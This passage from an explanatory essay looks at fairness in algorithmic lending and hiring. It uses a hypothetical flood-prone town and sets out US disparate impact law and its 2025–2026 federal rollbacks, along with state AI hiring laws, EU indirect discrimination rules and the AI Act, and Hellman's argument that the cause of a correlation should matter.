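Imprisonment has become more unequal since then. In 1997 Indigenous people made up about 3 percent of Canada's population and 12 percent of federal prisoners, who serve sentences of two years or more. By 2023 they made up about 5 percent of the population and a third of federal prisoners. Their share of federal prisoners rose from four times their share of the population to more than six times.

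These figures don't show what would have happened without *Gladue*, and the gap might have grown even faster. Police, prosecutors and parole boards also affect who is in prison, and Parliament has at times required minimum sentences that leave judges little discretion. Still, the trend is discouraging for anyone who hoped that sentencing alone would offset the effects of earlier injustice.

### Accurate prices and higher taxes

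In his short essay *Prediction and Fairness* (2014), Jeff Kaufman argues for letting lenders and insurers predict as well as they can and reducing inequality through taxes instead. Forbidding a lender to use some fact about people helps those whom the fact counts against, but the lender has to recover the money by charging everyone else more. Loans also become cheaper for risky borrowers, who then take out more of them, which raises the price for everyone further.

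In the town, a lender that couldn't use district would charge everyone $1,500. If half of North's borrowers found this too expensive and left, 250 of the remaining 1,500 people would default, and the price would rise to $1,667. If the rest of North left too, the price would reach $2,000, which is what people in South would have paid without the ban. How far the price rises depends on how many people can borrow elsewhere.

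Kaufman also points out that better information can help a disadvantaged group. He cites research by Wozniak on employers who had been guessing applicants' drug use from their race. Once these employers could test for drugs, they hired more black applicants. A rule against testing would have protected applicants' privacy but kept some of them from getting jobs.

Kaufman concludes that it should be better overall to allow unrestricted prediction and transfer money from rich to poor. In the town, the lender would charge everybody in South $2,000, and the council could pay each of B's 800 borrowers there $750. This again costs $600,000, but the borrowers could spend the money on something other than a loan, such as moving away from the river. Newcomers could also see the flood risk from the full price, while a cheap loan would encourage them to settle there.

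The transfers Kaufman has in mind depend on income, though, not on who suffered an injustice. They would help poor members of A in South, whom a payment to B would leave out, but do nothing for a prosperous member of B whose family the ban had forced to move. They fit a general concern for people who are badly off, but don't meet a claim that the council owes B something.

Kaufman warns that when someone argues it would be better to drop a restriction and add a transfer, many people will support dropping the restriction without making sure of the transfer. He therefore doesn't recommend unrestricted prediction by itself. The danger seems real, since a lender can change its prices at once, while a legislature may have to vote for the payments every year. The CFPB's 2026 rule came close to what he feared. It removed limits on neutral lending policies that burden some groups more than others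 and closed most race-based credit programmes, although nobody had offered transfers in exchange.

### Who gets the money, and what it can't repair

The available ways of choosing whom to pay are crude. Paying people who live in areas that lenders once redlined would miss most Black Americans. Urban Institute's *How People-Based Special Purpose Credit Programs Can Reduce the Racial Homeownership Gap* (2022) finds that only 8 percent of Black Americans now live in those areas, where they are the third-largest racial group, after white and Latino people. Paying by race would reach more of the people whom housing discrimination harmed, but also some whom it didn't. That option is now mostly closed to commercial lenders.

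The town council could divide its $600,000 equally among all 1,000 borrowers in South, giving each $600. Members of B would get $150 less than under the other scheme, and the 200 members of A would get the same amount as their neighbours. If refused mortgages had caused the extra defaults, this division would be fairer, because the banks wronged the whole district. If only the ban was unjust, members of A would be getting compensation for bad luck. The council might still prefer equal division, since nobody would have to prove their ancestry.

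Having to prove abuse can itself be a burden. To claim a grant, Amy would have to tell an official about the abuse and perhaps produce police reports. If every insurer charges everyone $102, she doesn't have to tell anybody. Pooling costs has this advantage over paying victims directly, even when the sums are equal.

A payment can also stigmatise the people who receive it, because employers or neighbours may assume that someone in a special programme couldn't have succeeded in an ordinary one. The evidence from Minnesota is mildly reassuring. Participants told Research in Action that classes with people in the same position had encouraged them, though some complained of poor communication from their coaches. These participants had chosen to take part, and those who stayed away might think differently.

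If the council's payments work as intended, members of B in South are no worse off financially than under the corrected scores. Hellman's principle then gives much less reason to object, because the higher price no longer adds to the harm of the ban. Eidelson's worry remains, because lenders would still treat most members of a visible group as bad risks, other people would notice, and the two groups would still live apart. The reason the council gives for the payments might matter here, because a letter admitting the ban was wrong would give B's families an acknowledgment that they wouldn't get from an ordinary tax credit for the same $750.

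Spending the money on flood control might do more. Without the floods, South's default rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent, which would mean 100 fewer defaults in each round of loans and save $1 million. A $6 million flood wall would pay for itself after six rounds. A's families in South would benefit as much as B's, nobody would have to file a claim, and the lender could accurately predict a 10 percent default rate for everyone in town.

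## What the law requires and forbids

The law may forbid a correction even when a lender is willing to pay for it. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment includes setting a stricter limit for B or choosing district as a feature in order to keep B out. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended the burden. The lender in the larger town never looks at group, but it approves 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B, so a refused borrower would have to complain of disparate impact.

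The Supreme Court first accepted a disparate impact claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for its better jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both excluded black workers more often than white ones. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. In 2015 the Court extended it to housing, including home loans.

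### Three steps, and how far accuracy goes

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out how a claim against an employer proceeds:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

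Claims about mortgages follow similar steps, and the town's borrowers would easily pass the first because B's selection rate is a quarter of A's. Under a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies issued in 1978, a group's rate is suspect if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's.

Accuracy matters mostly at the second step. The statute doesn't define business necessity, but the Uniform Guidelines let an employer justify a test with data showing that it predicts performance on important parts of the job. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that an accurate predictor of a job-related outcome would therefore usually pass. But the outcome it predicts has to fit the purpose it is used for. A hospital trying to find its sickest patients couldn't easily defend a score that predicts costs. The Guidelines also call for closer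 review when a test has a weak correlation with job performance and a large adverse impact.

Accuracy will often satisfy business necessity, but the lender may still lose if a better alternative exists. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 22 percent, and its uncorrected files put the risk in South at 24 percent. Correcting the files would lower that estimate to the true 20 percent, and everyone in South would get a loan. The lender would lend more accurately and B would do better, so a borrower could probably win at the third step.

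With correct files and the usual limit of 15 percent, the borrower has much less to offer. Lending to 600 more members of B would cost the lender $300,000, so it isn't equally effective. The third step works well against faulty records, wrong targets and overlooked features. It helps against a historically unfair correlation only if the lender can predict as well without using that correlation.

### The conflict with rules against using race

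New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that, under Title VII, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it takes race-based action to avoid that liability. The Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

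The conflict grew sharper in 2023, when the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully used applicants' race in choosing whom to admit. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it shows something about their character or abilities. A college could consider an essay by a member of B about what the ban did to their family, but it could not add points for belonging to B.

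The ruling concerned the Constitution and a law on federally funded programmes, so it doesn't directly govern a private lender, but courts may extend its reasoning. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that some might think the ruling undermines two older decisions that let employers adopt limited affirmative action plans, but the office doesn't rely on that view. The Supreme Court hasn't overruled either decision. Where the Constitution applies, a race-based remedy must address "specific, identified instances of past discrimination" that broke the law. The town's ban is more specific than discrimination in society at large, but the council would probably still have to show whom the ban had harmed.

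These rules affect each use of group data differently.

| Use of group data | Example in the town | US federal law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To audit | Compare approval rates for A and B | Generally lawful, but agencies discourage acting on the result |
| To train | Learn the effect of group, then enter the same average for everyone | Largely untested in court |
| To decide | Set a limit of 25 percent for B and 15 percent for A | Almost always disparate treatment |

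Separate limits for each group conflict most clearly with the law. In lending they conflict with the credit laws, and in employment with the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by group. The path-specific correction for the old ban has the same problem, because it makes an applicant's score depend on their group.

Averaging the group out is easier to defend, because no applicant's score depends on their own group. An opponent could reply that the developers still looked at race during training in order to change who gets loans.

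That objection matters because the Office of Legal Counsel treats even a neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, if a lender picks the model based on rent payments over the equally accurate one based on savings because the rent model refuses fewer members of B, its motive makes the choice suspect. Yet in the same opinion, the Office treats refusing an equally effective alternative as evidence of intent to discriminate. A company with two equally good models therefore seems to risk an accusation of discrimination whichever it chooses. *Ricci* suggests that choosing before anyone has applied would be safer.

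The lender could avoid much of this trouble by helping everyone in South, including the 200 members of A who live there. If it does so because banks once refused mortgages to the whole district, its purpose isn't racial.

### What federal agencies have changed

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. WIND-AM's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* reports that in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided to close its remaining disparate impact complaints.

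On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent. The opinion reads "business necessity" so loosely that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. It treats background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements as job-related unless a worker shows otherwise. On this reading, an employer wouldn't have to prove that its predictor was accurate.

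The DOJ opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) says that workers can still bring their own suits under Title VII.

The EEOC has since moved to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* reports that the agency also voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening job applicants with criminal histories. In that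 guidance, the agency had warned employers that an arrest doesn't prove someone committed a crime, so the guidance addressed faulty records as well as unequal results.

Credit law changed more directly. The statute against discrimination in lending doesn't mention disparate impact, but a federal regulation had long recognised it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. The same rule restricted special purpose credit programmes and narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. Rouzer notes that this ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches or advertised.

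In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would stop bringing any disparate impact cases. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* says that the agency will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. In January HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed removing its own disparate impact rules, but it apparently hasn't issued a final version. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises landlords and other housing providers to keep checking their policies for unequal effects whatever HUD does, because courts recognise disparate impact claims independently of HUD's rules.

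The position differs from field to field:

| Field | Change by federal agencies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | EEOC closed its cases and is withdrawing guidance | Title VII and private suits |
| Credit | Regulation dropped disparate impact in July 2026 | Dispute over what the statute means; suits against the new rule |
| Housing, including mortgages | HUD proposed removing its rules | The 2015 Supreme Court ruling and private suits |
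| Federally funded programmes, including schools | Justice and Education Departments dropped their rules | Claims of intentional discrimination |

A mortgage lender is therefore still exposed to disparate impact claims under housing law, while a car lender may not be.

### The government's reasons and the critics' replies

The FTC argues that almost any policy affects some group more than another, so companies can protect themselves only by balancing their results by race. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could find a real job qualification with no disparate impact on any protected group, and hasn't had to pay. This shows how easy the first step can be, but a worker who passes it can still lose, depending largely on how courts apply the next two steps.

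A second argument bears more directly on historical injustice. The FTC quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that supporters of disparate impact blame an institution for disparities that exist outside it. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly wants workers to prove that the employer's practice, rather than "external factors", caused the impact. The lender could say that it merely lends according to risk and that the council's ban put B in South.

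If courts applied this argument strictly, it would excuse every employer whose applicants had been treated unfairly elsewhere, which would be hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power didn't run North Carolina's segregated schools. The Supreme Court mentioned those schools in its opinion and still held the company responsible for a diploma requirement that kept people with inferior schooling out of better jobs.

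The government also says that judges can detect hidden intent without a disparate impact rule. That is less reassuring when a computer selects the features, because there may be no hidden intent to detect. Former FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called disparate impact analysis critical because direct evidence of intent is so difficult to find. The FTC quotes this passage to reject his wider legal theory.

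The credit rule drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Housing groups sued to overturn the rule, arguing that it contradicts the statute and exceeds the bureau's authority, as WBK's *Housing Advocacy Groups Sue CFPB to Vacate Final Rule Amending Reg B* reports. The plaintiffs' lawyers in a later suit against the rule say that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often, whatever their credit score, income or loan size. Such evidence bears more on disparate treatment, because it compares applicants whose files look similar to the lender. The case for a disparate impact rule rests on applicants whose files differ because of injustice.

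The data that auditors need are also in dispute. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask about race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. The FTC calls this method "sordid" and cites its high error rates for minorities. In the town, an auditor who assumed that everyone in South belonged to B and everyone in North to A would find approval rates of 0 percent for B and 100 percent for A, when the true rates are 20 and 80 percent. But an auditor who counted each South resident as 80 percent likely to belong to B, and each North resident as 20 percent likely, would get the right answer here, because the lender's decision depends only on district. The criticism is therefore a good reason to use probabilities and report the uncertainty, and a weaker reason to stop measuring.

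Since 1966, private companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workforce by race and sex each year. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2 to 1 on July 21, 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports might encourage employers to discriminate. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, said the agency was damaging its ability to protect workers. Employers now have conflicting incentives. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) finds that the June opinion complicates their decisions about whether to keep testing hiring tools, although workers can still sue over bias that such tests might have caught.

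### States and private lawsuits

Some states have moved the other way. California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing disparate impact rules to hiring software. They require employers to keep records for four years and make bias testing, or the lack of such testing, relevant to a claim. A bias audit that a cautious federal contractor might avoid could therefore help it in a California court.

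An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. The proxy rule doesn't distinguish between a ZIP code that is risky because it floods and one that is risky because banks withheld credit.

Colorado's AI law of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful differences in impact. Legislators postponed it before it took effect, and in May 2026 they apparently replaced that duty with narrower ones about notice, explanation and human review, due to start in 2027. A federal executive order of December 2025 had criticised the original law for potentially forcing models to produce false results. That worry is reasonable when a correction would change an accurate score,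 but it doesn't apply to a score learned from faulty records, because the correction makes that score more accurate.

States can also pursue lenders. In 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which had used the average default rate at an applicant's college in its lending decisions. The state said this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest denied wrongdoing, and the settlement leaves open whether a court would have accepted the college rate as an accurate guide to risk.

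The leading hiring case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, accepting that a software company could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The judge did not find in either decision that the software discriminated. The age claim rests on a different statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address.

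In 2025, Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM, alleging that its hiring software used facts such as ZIP codes and schools as stand-ins for race. To win on disparate impact, Harper would have to show how the software affected applicants as a group, which is difficult from outside the company.

### The European Union

Indirect discrimination is the EU equivalent of disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Accurate predictions help to show that the means are appropriate, but a lender would also have to show that no less harmful method would achieve the aim and that the harm isn't out of proportion to it.

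The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in the *CHEZ* case of 2015. An electricity company in a Bulgarian town had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district and about 1.7 metres up elsewhere, on the grounds that residents of the district tampered with them. A shopkeeper who wasn't Roma complained, and the court held that she could do so because she suffered the same disadvantage. It added that the practice could be excessive even if nothing else would prevent tampering. The case would be a useful precedent for the 200 members of A in South.

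In 2018 a Finnish tribunal went further in restricting the use of group statistics, prohibiting a credit company from scoring applicants partly on sex, first language, age and place of residence. The company had refused a loan to a man who would have got it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal objected that the company had judged him by other people's payment records and not his own. That objection applies to any score based on other people's records, whether or not past unfairness shaped them.

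The EU's AI Act adds duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The town's corrected files would meet the requirement on errors, but the lender would still have to ask whether using them amounted to indirect discrimination.

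Checking for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The AI Act makes an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first consider whether other data, including artificial data, would work. They must limit access to the ethnicity data, avoid sharing them with other parties, and delete them after correcting the bias. The exception covers auditing and some uses in training, but it does not permit a lender to set different limits for A and B. EU equality law separately allows some narrowly defined measures to compensate disadvantaged groups.

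These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states apparently agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The rules on indirect discrimination already apply.

### Does any law ask why the correlation exists?

The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk partly because it could perpetuate "historical patterns of discrimination", according to the Act's preamble. But the duty in Article 10 concerns bias and its likely effects. It doesn't require anyone to find out what caused a correlation, such as whether a river or a bank made South risky.

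Under the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, US employers were to look at history by considering circumstances that might result from "discrimination by other persons or institutions". The Office of Legal Counsel criticised this phrase in particular because it meant employers should respond to disparities they hadn't caused. The EEOC rescinded the guidelines on June 29, 2026, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

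Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* (2020) makes the best argument that the cause of a correlation matters in existing law. It considers when the US Constitution lets a government use sex to predict another trait. Courts have rejected many such uses even when the generalisation was broadly true, but have accepted others that they attribute to "real differences" between men and women. Hellman proposes that courts should ask why sex predicts the trait, and that the government should presumptively not rely on sex if past injustice is the likely reason. She argues that this test explains the decisions better than the courts' own mixture of rules.

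In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a rule under which the armed forces automatically treated servicemen's wives as dependents but made servicewomen prove that their husbands depended on them. Most wives probably did depend on their husbands' pay, partly because employers had shut women out of good jobs. In 2001 the Court allowed different citizenship rules for children born abroad to unmarried parents, depending on whether the mother or the father was the American citizen. It reasoned that a mother is always present at the birth, and that difference between mothers and fathers did not result from injustice.

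In *Califano v. Webster* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a Social Security formula that based pensions on average past earnings and let women leave out three more low-earning years than men. The Court upheld this difference as compensation for discrimination at work. The earnings records were accurate, but they reflected that discrimination, so Congress had openly adjusted the formula by sex. After the Harvard ruling, a similar adjustment by race would be very hard to defend.

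Other cases fit Hellman's reading less well. In 1976 the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had figures showing that young men were arrested for drunk driving far more often than young women, and it's hard to attribute that difference to an injustice against men. Many judges would say these decisions are about stereotypes, or about treating people as individuals. Hellman could reply that she is offering the best justification for the cases as a whole, not describing what judges had in mind.

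The larger difficulty for the town's borrowers is that the governments in these cases used sex openly. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a neutral feature. Massachusetts gave military veterans first claim on state jobs, and about 98 percent of its veterans were men, largely because the armed forces had long restricted women's service. The reason for the correlation was plain, but the Court upheld the preference because legislators hadn't adopted it to exclude women. A lender that uses district is more like Massachusetts than like the armed forces. To help B, courts would have to extend Hellman's principle from group membership to the features that past injustice has tied to it, and *Feeney* is an obstacle to doing so.
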